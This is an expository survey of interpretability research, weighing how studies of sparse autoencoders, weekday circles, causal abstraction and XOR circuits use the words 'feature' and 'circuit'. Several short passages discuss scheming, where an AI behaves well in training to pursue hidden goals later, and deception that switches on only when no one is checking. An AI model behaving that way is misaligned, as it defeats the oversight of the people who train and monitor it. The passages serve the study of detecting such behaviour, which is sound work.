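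Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the sixteen attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters, and found patterns that separated the heads of the "induction circuit", which continues repeated sequences, from the others. They took this name from experimental work and meant the same heads by it, but the measurements behind the name differ. Susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the changes in loss that ablation produces, and no simple relation to what other researchers call prediction and suppression neurons. Two groups can therefore agree on which heads belong to a circuit when one means that the behaviour breaks without those heads and the other means that the heads respond alike when the data change. The agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because one pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second,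 so any finer distinctions rest on the remaining 5% and 1%.

This programme is based on the assumptions that the structure inside a model reflects patterns in its data, and that one can understand a trained network by studying the many networks that differ slightly from it. Researchers can describe both assumptions without referring to features.

Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues use parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of components. They train the components to be simple, with only a few needed for any one input. Ideally, each component is a mechanism, meaning one piece of the network's algorithm. A feature is whatever a mechanism reads or writes. Smith had suggested that circuits might be the basic objects and features a by-product, and parameter decomposition turns that suggestion into a method.

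One reason to start with mechanisms is that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations, even if every feature is a direction. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, one for an animal's furriness and one for its size. A bear has the activations (0.71, 0.71). Some mechanisms read furriness to predict whether the animal will make someone sneeze, and others read size to predict whether it fits through a door. Another reads along the direction (0.71, 0.71) to retrieve the fact that bears hibernate. The network therefore uses three variables, with the values 0.71 for furry, 0.71 for large and 1 for bear.

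A dictionary must reconstruct the activations by summing its entries. Either one unit of "bear" or 0.71 of "furry" plus 0.71 of "large" does this. Using all three gives (1.42, 1.42), which is twice the correct value. Halving each value corrects the sum, but then only half of what the hibernation mechanism reads seems to come from "bear", with a quarter each from "furry" and "large". A circuit diagram from this dictionary would show three inputs where the mechanism uses one variable. Dropping "bear" leaves the hibernation mechanism with two inputs, or fifty if the model describes animals by fifty attributes. Dropping the attributes instead would connect the mechanism for doors to every animal the model represents.

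Whether "bear" counts as a feature depends on whether a feature must be able to vary independently of the others or only has to be something the network uses. One could argue that the attributes are the real units and "bear" is only a name for a common combination of them, since this layer cannot represent a small bear. But some of the network's mechanisms read the combination directly, and those mechanisms are much harder to understand without it.

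The example also has three features in two dimensions, so it counts as superposition. The bear direction overlaps with the other two because bears are furry and large, not because the network is short of space, which is the usual explanation for superposition.

### Features at a chosen scale

Greenspan and colleagues hold that the number of features in a model depends on how closely one looks. They draw on renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to describe the same system at different resolutions. To describe a magnet, for instance, a physicist can replace each small block of atoms with its average, adjust the strengths of the interactions so that the large-scale predictions stay the same, and repeat. Physicists call details "irrelevant" if they shrink with each step and "relevant" if they grow.

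They see a rough parallel in sparse autoencoders. A small dictionary may have one entry for scientists, which splits into entries for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary. To extend the example, suppose these three entries raise the probability that a text mentions a university by 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9 percentage points. If a researcher needs this probability only to within a point, a single "scientist" feature that raises it by 5 points is enough. But if the question is whether the text will mention relativity, merging the entries loses the relevant distinction between Einstein and the other two. Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on the behaviour being measured and how much error is acceptable.

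This approach aims to guarantee that, given the coarse description, no change confined to the discarded details can alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. With such a guarantee, researchers could rule out a dangerous behaviour without a complete list of features. Greenspan and colleagues admit that they don't know which scales are natural for a network or whether the guarantee is achievable in realistic models. They also warn of "dangerously irrelevant" features, a physics term for details that fade from the coarse description but still have a decisive effect, as a rare trigger for deception easily could.

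Greenspan and colleagues are unusual among theorists in making "feature" a central term. They complain that interpretability researchers apply it both to a true property of the data and to the part of the model that represents that property. In a footnote, they add that AI researchers tend to use the word "haphazardly".

Their own usage isn't consistent either. They define a feature in the main text as any component that is natural to the model and captures meaningful structure, including quantities that depend on pairs of inputs, but in the glossary as something a person can understand. A pattern of similarities between thousands of inputs could easily meet the first definition but not the second. The paper therefore contains both sides of the disagreement about human understanding that Elhage and colleagues described in 2022.

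The main text also gives circuits as an example of features, while the glossary lists features among the things that make up circuits. The apparent circularity makes some sense in a theory of scales, where a group of interacting parts at one resolution can be a single part at a coarser one. Superposition matters less in this programme than in Elhage and colleagues' work. Greenspan and colleagues want a new toy model of how features combine into larger ones rather than how they interfere.

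### Circuits with no known location

"Circuit" also appears in arguments about what AI systems will want, often where nobody has looked inside a network. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, holds that values grow out of many shards, small pieces of decision-making that are each active in particular situations. When a baby grabs a pouch of juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens whatever computations led to the grabbing, and repetition leaves the baby with a juice shard. Writers who reason this way about AI commonly say that training strengthens or weakens circuits. People who write about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later, use the word similarly when they ask whether training would favour circuits that pursue a hidden goal.

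A circuit in this sense is whatever part of the network is responsible for a tendency. The definition doesn't specify nodes or connections, so no one can ablate such a circuit or test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. The idea may still be useful. By studying how traits were inherited, geneticists reasoned productively about genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of.

However, these arguments usually work only if the circuits are at least partly separate, so that training can strengthen one and leave another alone. If a hidden goal and ordinary helpfulness depend on mostly the same weights, it isn't clear what it would mean for training to favour one circuit over the other. A tendency might also have no distinct part of the network behind it, just as AlphaZero avoids the trap without representing it. Findings about induction circuits don't help with either problem,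 but because the word "circuit" is used in both cases, a reader may think that somebody has already found the circuits for goals.

### The objection that the structure is elsewhere

All these programmes assume that the structure worth finding is in the network, or at least leaves a readable trace there. *The limited upside of interpretability* challenges this assumption. An advanced AI acts in an environment that responds to it, and the combined system may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. Detailed knowledge of the AI's internals would then be little help in predicting its behaviour. The essay allows that coarser models of the whole system might reliably predict a limited range of things in new situations. This resembles Hendrycks's position and is fairly close to what Greenspan and colleagues hope for.

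Even a chatbot runs its network many times to produce an answer. It generates a token, adds it to the text, and reads the whole text again, so part of a long argument exists in the text rather than in the activations at any one moment. An economist would similarly struggle to explain a bank run by examining one depositor, whose fear makes sense only because of what the other depositors are doing. Some critics make the same point about alignment, which they regard as a relation between a model and other things that can't be determined from the model alone.

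Part of this has a good reply. If a model behaves differently in two situations, something in its activations must differ between them, since its output depends on nothing else. If it deceives users only when no one is checking, it must somehow register whether anyone is checking. Researchers can look for that difference without modelling the rest of the world. But the difference need not be a direction, have a name, or mean the same thing in other contexts. Looking for it also doesn't help much with behaviour that emerges only over thousands of steps, each of which may look ordinary.

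The main terms of the theory-led programmes, and the two looser uses of "circuit", refer to the following:

| Programme | Word | What the word refers to | What a trained model is assumed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Explanation | A formal account from which an algorithm can estimate the network's behaviour | A computation like any other, but far more complex |
| Computational mechanics | Belief state | The probabilities of the hidden states of the process behind the text | A nearly ideal predictor |
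| Natural abstractions | Natural latent | A variable that meets the conditions of mediation and redundancy | A Bayesian agent whose concepts may match ours |
| Singular learning theory | Circuit | Attention heads that respond alike to changes in the data | One of many similar networks, with a structure that reflects its data |
| Parameter decomposition | Mechanism | A simple component of the weights | A sum of mechanisms, few of which matter for any one input |
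| Scale-aware interpretability | Feature | A component that matters for a chosen behaviour at a chosen scale | A system with several levels of description |
| Shard theory | Circuit | Whatever computations past rewards have strengthened | A collection of tendencies, each active in certain situations |
| Writing on scheming | Circuit | Whatever part of the network pursues a given goal | A system whose goals have at least partly separate causes |

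## Experiments that separate the meanings

The different senses of "feature" refer to the same thing for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, but often to different things in language models. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which one sense of "feature" gives a different answer from another, and others have run similar experiments on "circuit".

### One model, two dictionaries

If sparse autoencoders find a model's own list of features, two of them trained on the same activations should find the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on several models. In their main experiment, they trained two autoencoders, each with about 32,000 dictionary entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting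 weights differed.

Dictionary entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this twice, once comparing the weights that determine when an entry is active and once comparing the directions that entries add to the rebuilt activations. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times and the angle between the partners was no more than about 45 degrees. Only 42% of entries were shared. For autoencoders with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

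Incomplete sampling from a longer list of true features could explain why the dictionaries differ if some features are much harder to find than others. If every run had the same chance of finding every feature, two dictionaries that each contained 42% of the list would share 42% of their entries. Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia. With equal chances, only 0.58⁸ of a dictionary's entries, or about 1%, would be missing from all eight others, but the actual figure was about 35%. The most frequently active entries appeared in every dictionary and most of the rarest appeared in only one, but many unshared entries were active more often than shared ones.

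The unshared entries were harder to interpret on average, but they weren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, which no entry in the other dictionary did, and an automated test scored that description at 0.87 out of 1.

How much the dictionaries disagree depends partly on the autoencoder and its training. Larger dictionaries shared fewer entries, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders with the classic sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep only the *k* largest activations, and earlier studies of small dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap. These results count against treating any one dictionary as the model's list of features. The model may still have such a list, though, because dictionaries that recover it inaccurately would also disagree.

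### What a larger dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. An added entry that reduces the error in the rebuilt activations carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error increases, the entry duplicates information already in the dictionary.

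The dictionary with 1,536 entries has one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 has nothing similar. The smaller dictionary also does noticeably worse on text where that entry is active, so it is missing something rather than just describing it more coarsely. Other entries in the larger dictionaries each resemble several entries in a smaller one, which suggests they are combinations of those entries.

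To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, treating each direction as a piece of data. The second autoencoder broke down the entry for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When they gave a language model descriptions of an entry's parts and five candidates for the original entry, the model picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

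The experiment shows that a researcher can break down the Einstein entry, but not that the model does. The second autoencoder had a sparsity constraint, and the autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The remaining 45% might include whatever is specific to Einstein. If "feature" means a unit of computation, whether the Einstein direction counts as a feature depends on whether later layers use it as a whole, as one mechanism used "bear" in the hibernation example, or use only its parts. Leask and colleagues did not test that, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

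### A silent entry for the letter S

A dictionary entry can have a clear name and the right direction and still fail to track the property it is named after. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found an entry that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the model can spell the word and a linear probe detects the S.

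A different entry, which responds to the word "short", supplies the missing information. Its direction overlaps with the probe's S direction about a fifth as much as the main S entry's does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating it greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer S. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of its direction along the probe, ablating what remained had no significant effect.

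They call this absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. The "short" feature never occurs without the "starts with S" feature, so a single entry that covers both incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, just as "red cube" did compared with "red" plus "cube". In a test with four artificial features in 50 dimensions, an autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. The features were linear, sparse and not in superposition, so none of the usual difficulties caused the absorption. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that in the extreme case, where two features always occur together, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

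Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by Google DeepMind. None of the released autoencoders matched the linear probe at detecting first letters. This fits what Google DeepMind concluded in 2025, that simpler tools are better for finding a known concept. A probe learns from labelled examples of the property, while an autoencoder is trained only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity.

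"The S feature is inactive on *short*" is therefore true if "feature" means the dictionary entry, but false if it means the direction. Confusing the two would matter more if the entry were for deception, because one kind of deception might have its own entry, and the general entry might not activate on it.

### Days of the week in a circle

A feature might also need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a list of one or more numbers to some of the inputs. Any two features combined would also fit that definition, so they look for irreducible features, which can't be split into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog.

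Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and examined the activations rebuilt from each group alone. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each formed a circle in calendar order, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. These three groups ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 in GPT-2 on a combined measure of irreducibility.

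Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the equivalent questions about months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. In a given layer, the researchers then moved the model's point on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activations for the day's name with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so a model can have a well-formed circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

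The day of the week is one feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, a circle in two dimensions of activation space, but it is four or seven features if each dictionary entry counts as one. Entries can't take negative values, so a dictionary needs four of them to cover the circle with the directions up, down, left and right. It can also use seven entries, one for each day. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call these arrangements global and local. The classic sparsity penalty favours the local one, because a day that falls between two of the four directions needs two active entries in the global arrangement and only one in the local.

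### Two meanings of "non-linear feature"

Engels and colleagues first called their paper "Not All Language Model Features Are Linear". Readers could take that title in two ways. If "feature" means a property of the input, a non-linear feature is one whose values don't run along a line as temperatures do. Days of the week are an example, because they repeat in a cycle. If "feature" means the model's representation, a non-linear feature is one that the model stores in a form no weighted sum of activations can recover.

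The weekday circle is non-linear only in the first way. Number the days *d* from 0 to 6, and the circle has the coordinates

*x* = cos(2π*d*/7) and *y* = sin(2π*d*/7)

Neither coordinate is a linear function of *d*, but each is a fixed weighted sum of activations, so two directions recover all the information in the circle. The experiment is evidence against the claim that every feature has one dimension, but not against the claim that models store features linearly.

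The new title adds the word "One-Dimensionally". In a footnote, Engels and colleagues credit the discussion their first version prompted and agree that their features are linear in the sense of lying in a small linear subspace. They withdrew no results but conceded that the old title seemed to reject a claim their experiments had not tested. Olah had argued that this claim was the more important of the two.

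Researchers now divide the linear representation hypothesis into two parts, but not always the same two. For Engels and colleagues, the first part is that every representation lies along a line, and the second is that activations are sparse sums of such representations. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024), the first part is that features are directions, and the second is that they are one-dimensional. Rejecting the first part would therefore mean different things in the two papers.

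### Storage by size

Csordás and colleagues did find a representation that is non-linear in the second way. They used recurrent networks, which process one token at a time and store all their information about earlier tokens in a single list of activations. The task was to repeat a sequence of up to nine random tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 30, after the whole sequence had been presented.

The smallest networks stored tokens much as the number 314 stores digits. The number holds three digits in one dimension, and the size of each contribution (300, 10 and 4) shows the digit's position. Multiplying 314 by a fixed weight never isolates the 1, so one has to recognise the 3, subtract 300 and look at what is left. The networks gave a token the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by the size of its contribution. They output the token with the largest contribution first,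 subtracted that contribution and went on to the next token.

To establish this, Csordás and colleagues tried to change one token in a network's memory without disturbing the others, on three assumptions about how the network stores it. The table gives the share of attempts that worked:

| Number of neurons | A separate subspace for each position | A separate subspace for each adjacent pair | Position marked by size |
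|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 48 and 64 neurons are counterexamples to the strong linear representation hypothesis if a feature is "the token in second place", because that feature has no subspace of its own. If a feature is just a token, it still has a direction, and the memory is still roughly a sum of scaled directions, so the non-linearity is in how the network reads the memory.

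These are small networks of a type now rarely used for language models, and the method suits only memories that a network reads in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar, but they did not check. In the bottom row of the table, which covers the largest networks, the description by size works 94% of the time and the linear description works every time, so a successful intervention doesn't show that its description is the only one that fits.

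### What the circle is for

If features are units of computation, researchers who find a circle in a network also need to find out how the network uses it, because different algorithms can use the same circle. Small networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face are an example. According to Engels and colleagues' summary of that work, researchers first found that networks that solve the task arrange the numbers in circles. Nanda and colleagues then worked out a "clock" algorithm in one such network, and Zhong and colleagues later found networks that use a different algorithm, called "pizza".

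The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers by multiplying their coordinates:

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 2 is at 60 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 120 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 240, the position of their sum, 8. But 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. The network therefore needs further circles on which the two numbers aren't opposite. If features are properties or directions, both algorithms have the same features but compute different intermediate variables.

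Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B, when asked what month is six months after August, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The model doesn't use either of the two methods described above to add days and months, though either would have been a natural guess.

The evidence comes from patching activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting those where it oddly answered 114 instead of 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers after patching. A model going round a circle of twelve months would not have needed to distinguish them. The model had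 combined the inputs by layer 18, but the circle for the answer appeared at the end of the prompt only in layers 22 to 25.

Engels and colleagues changed which day the model took as its starting point, and the circle may well carry that information, so this result doesn't contradict their measurements. But they also described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation for these tasks, and in Llama 3.1 8B the addition uses other variables. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently, and Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and the slightly older Llama 3 8B.

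The same experiments bear on polysemanticity. In layer 18, 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the same block cut it only to 86%. One of the 28 responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00. Those sums are 13, 13 and 33, and the neuron's activity repeats every ten steps. It therefore has one function in the algorithm, much like Smith's loop counter, although someone who described it by its inputs would call it polysemantic.

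*Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) learns a separate circuit for each cyclic task and finds that the circuits share few neurons. Feucht and colleagues instead selected neurons by what they write to a subspace that matters for the sum. How much two tasks have in common may depend on the procedure used to pick out their circuits.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues also noticed that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday on the circle, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but doubt this interpretation. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a time of day moved a weekday's point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

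In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day in a different part of its activations from the weekday circle.

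Moving around the circle in an early layer also changed the model's later activations in steps, with little effect near each day and rapid change in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. They acknowledge that the model's tendency to output weekday names contributes to the steps, and that weekdays, being discrete, may be unusually likely to show this pattern. Engels and colleagues' definition does not require continuity, so the circle can still be a two-dimensional feature. But fitting a curve to the activations does not establish that every point on it has a meaning in the model.

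Belief states are a case where intermediate points should be meaningful. Shai and colleagues predicted that the belief states in a transformer's residual stream would form a fractal pattern, and then found it. Because the prediction came first, this is stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards. Engels and colleagues call it a clear example of a feature that needs several dimensions, but the result is limited to small models and artificial data.

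Gupta and colleagues tried a related test on Llama, with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the weekday circle represented probabilities, an even split between the two days might lie between them. But the activations stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. The circle was the most obvious place to look for probabilities in this model, and they were not there. Llama may represent them elsewhere, so the result doesn't rule out the theory of belief states.

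### When a circuit explains a behaviour

To claim that a model "computes 6 + 8 and then converts the result", researchers need a standard for when that description is true of the network and not merely consistent with its answers. Feucht and colleagues used causal abstraction. In this approach, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm and says which parts of the network hold each of its variables. The algorithm is a faithful account if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network always have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents this approach as a common foundation for most methods in the field, including patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

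The task XOR, which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on, is small enough to show how this works. Two possible algorithms use different intermediate variables:

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm answers 1 if "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. The second answers 1 if either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network uses the first algorithm and that a certain neuron holds "A and B". The researcher runs the network on the inputs 1 and 0, but replaces that neuron's activation with its activation from a run on 1 and 1. If the researcher is right, the answer should change from 1 to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps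 in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer under the same swap.

This test is stricter than keeping a circuit, deleting the rest and checking that the answers stay the same, because it also checks the steps in between. For large models, researchers usually settle for an approximate match, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out.

### Eighty-five circuits for one task

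More than one explanation can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They first looked for parts of the network that give all the right answers with everything else removed, and found 85. They then counted the ways to label each part's neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found 536 per part on average, or more than 45,000 in total. Next, they started instead from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the algorithms' variables. They found 159 arrangements with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

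The figure of 85 overstates how much the circuits differ. The network has only 18 connections, so the circuits overlap heavily, and some may differ only by a connection that does nothing useful. But the stricter test accepted two algorithms with different intermediate steps, which give conflicting accounts of what the network computes. This is probably partly because XOR has only four basic inputs, which leaves few ways for an explanation to fail. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks.

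Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, by contrast, raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can exhaustively search language models, so it is unknown how far the problem extends to them.

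The results may not matter to someone who wants a circuit only to predict or change a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over searches based on interchange interventions. Critics argued that such a search can activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent how the model works. Defenders answered, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict and control behaviour. Both sides can be right, because they want different things from an explanation.

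Researchers who want the algorithm the network really uses cannot rely on choosing the smallest circuit, since several can be about equally small. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which an explanation has to account for every part of the network and justify what it leaves out. They also consider that there may be no unique answer, much as two formulations of classical mechanics posit different quantities but make identical predictions.

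### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

In some of these disputes, both sides can accept every measurement and need only say which sense they mean:

| Question | One sense | Another sense |
|---|---|---|
| How many features do the days of the week make? | One, as a property with a two-dimensional representation | Four or seven, as dictionary entries |
| Did the weekday circle refute linear representation? | Yes, if "linear" means one-dimensional | No, if it means readable by weighted sums |
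| Is the S feature active on "short"? | Yes, as a direction | No, as a dictionary entry |
| Is a neuron that tracks sums in steps of ten polysemantic? | Yes, judged by what its inputs are about | No, judged by its role in the algorithm |
| Did Méloux and colleagues find the circuit for XOR? | They found 85, if a circuit is any part that does the task alone | Not yet, if it is the one algorithm the network uses |

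Other disputes are about facts, so agreeing on terms wouldn't settle them. The patching experiments provide fairly clear evidence that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add months by rotating a circle. Present autoencoders don't converge on one dictionary. Nobody knows whether large transformers store anything important in the way the small recurrent networks did.

The question of whether a trained model has one correct set of units is harder to classify. Engels and colleagues write of finding a model's "ground truth" variables, while Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activation space. Defining a feature as a "unit of computation" makes the question clear but doesn't answer it. Repeated failure to find such a set is some evidence that there isn't one, but researchers would also fail if the set existed and sparsity were the wrong guide to it. One, several or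 none of the 85 circuits might pass a stricter test.

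## Joint papers, surveys and recorded disagreements

Some disputes about features and circuits would end if both sides said which sense of the term they meant. The best evidence of whether researchers do this is in their joint papers and public arguments. Joint papers need to be read with some care, because co-authors can accept the same sentence for different reasons.

### One review with 29 authors

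*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest joint statement. Its 29 authors work at nearly twenty organisations and include people from most of the experimental programmes: Batson and Lindsey from Anthropic, Nanda from Google DeepMind, Geiger, who works on causal abstraction, and Sharkey and Bushnaq, who work on parameter decomposition. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne represent singular learning theory. Nobody from the Alignment Research Center is an author, and neither are Wentworth, Hendrycks, Shai or Riechers. The review is therefore much better evidence about the experimental programmes than about the theory-led ones.

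Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined the authors' views into one text for the funder Schmidt Sciences. According to a note under the abstract, the text doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author.

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Because either ability is enough, people with quite different standards can accept the definition. Turner and colleagues, who hope to read a network like a program, would want the predictions. Google DeepMind's team could be satisfied with a practical result on a proxy task.

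The main nouns have less fixed meanings. The authors prefer "latent" to "feature" for a dictionary entry and acknowledge that the field has no settled definition of "feature". They treat finding a circuit as a procedure in which researchers must decide what counts as a node, so they don't commit to heads, neurons or dictionary entries.

They are more definite about what the parts of a network are not. They write in one heading that networks "do not naturally decompose into architectural components" such as neurons, heads or layers, and their first evidence is that neurons are polysemantic. They cite Rigotti and colleagues' study of monkeys as a biological example, although Rigotti's group had called the same behaviour mixed selectivity and considered it useful.

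They then ask how best to carve a network "at its joints". The metaphor implies there are joints, but each author can have different ones in mind, such as dictionary entries, components of the weights, or structures that form during training. This is much like Star and Griesemer's maps of California, where everyone accepted the outline and each group filled in the rest. Cammarata now thinks most neurons are clean and would probably not accept even the outline.

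The review also accommodates different methods. In reverse engineering, which includes sparse autoencoders, researchers start with a component and look for its role. In concept-based interpretability, which includes probes for a known concept, they start with a role and look for a component that fills it. A reader can use both approaches without deciding which one finds the real features.

### What two of the authors had said in 2023

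Thirteen months before the review appeared, Bushnaq and Nanda had argued about whether superposition exists. The argument is in the comments on a conversation that Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) published as *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*

Wentworth started the exchange by complaining that the field was taking the wrong approach. He said researchers should look for a fairly small set of variables that almost completely determines some other part of the network, because they could then ignore everything else. (This resembles the mediation condition for natural latents.) Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the field was already doing exactly this, since circuits are sparse subgraphs and sparse autoencoders are designed to look for sparsity. Bushnaq answered that sparse autoencoders do almost the opposite of what Wentworth wanted.

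Shah and Nanda meant something different by "sparse" than Bushnaq did. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and an autoencoder describes it with 16,000 dictionary entries, of which 50 are active on any one input. Shah and Nanda would call this sparse because only 50 numbers matter at a time. But a different 50 matter on the next input, so anyone tracing what the layer can pass on has to keep track of 16,000 variables instead of 1,000. Bushnaq wanted a fixed list of fewer than 1,000 variables that would work for every input.

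Nanda thought the large number of variables was an unavoidable result of superposition. Bushnaq replied that superposition is "basically not real and a confused concept", and Nanda suspected that they were talking past each other. The evidence for superposition seemed clear to Nanda, because if a dictionary has 16 times as many entries as the layer has dimensions, and half of the entries are interpretable, there are eight interpretable directions for every dimension.

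Bushnaq answered with an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty layers draw the animal those numbers describe. An autoencoder trained on the later layers would probably find entries for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe", but the later layers do not use the concept of a giraffe. If someone set the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one even if its training data contained no unicorns, which a researcher could not have predicted from a list of animals.

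This model can have more interpretable directions than dimensions, which is what Nanda meant by superposition. But the drawing algorithm has only fifty variables, so there is no superposition if a feature has to be a variable that the algorithm uses. Both could accept this description, so to that extent Nanda was right that they were talking past each other.

The discussion then turned to the empirical question of whether language models resemble the animal-drawing model. The commenter nostalgebraist argued that they mostly don't. A language model has a huge number of tasks but performs only about one at a time. Separate variables for every task would need far more room than a layer has, and would mostly describe impossible combinations, such as the height of an animal in a drawing together with the mood of a Latin verb. It therefore makes sense for the model to reuse the same dimensions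 for different tasks. An autoencoder's limited dictionary must also cover all the tasks, so it might end up with fifty entries for the animal variables rather than a thousand for separate animals.

Sam Marks, lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, proposed a partial test. If a dictionary only picks up patterns in the text, it should look just as good for a network that has learned nothing. Marks and two collaborators had already trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M with its weights replaced by random numbers. The most interesting entries responded to a single token, such as "man", and most of the others were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. Dictionaries for the trained network looked much better.

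Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, reported a similar result from that project. Greenblatt added that the project's automated scores had been about as high for the random network as for the trained one, perhaps because entries for single tokens are easy to describe. The experiment is good evidence that dictionaries depend on what a network has learned. But it doesn't show that a network uses the dictionary entries as variables, which was Bushnaq's main doubt, because the trained animal-drawing model would pass the same test.

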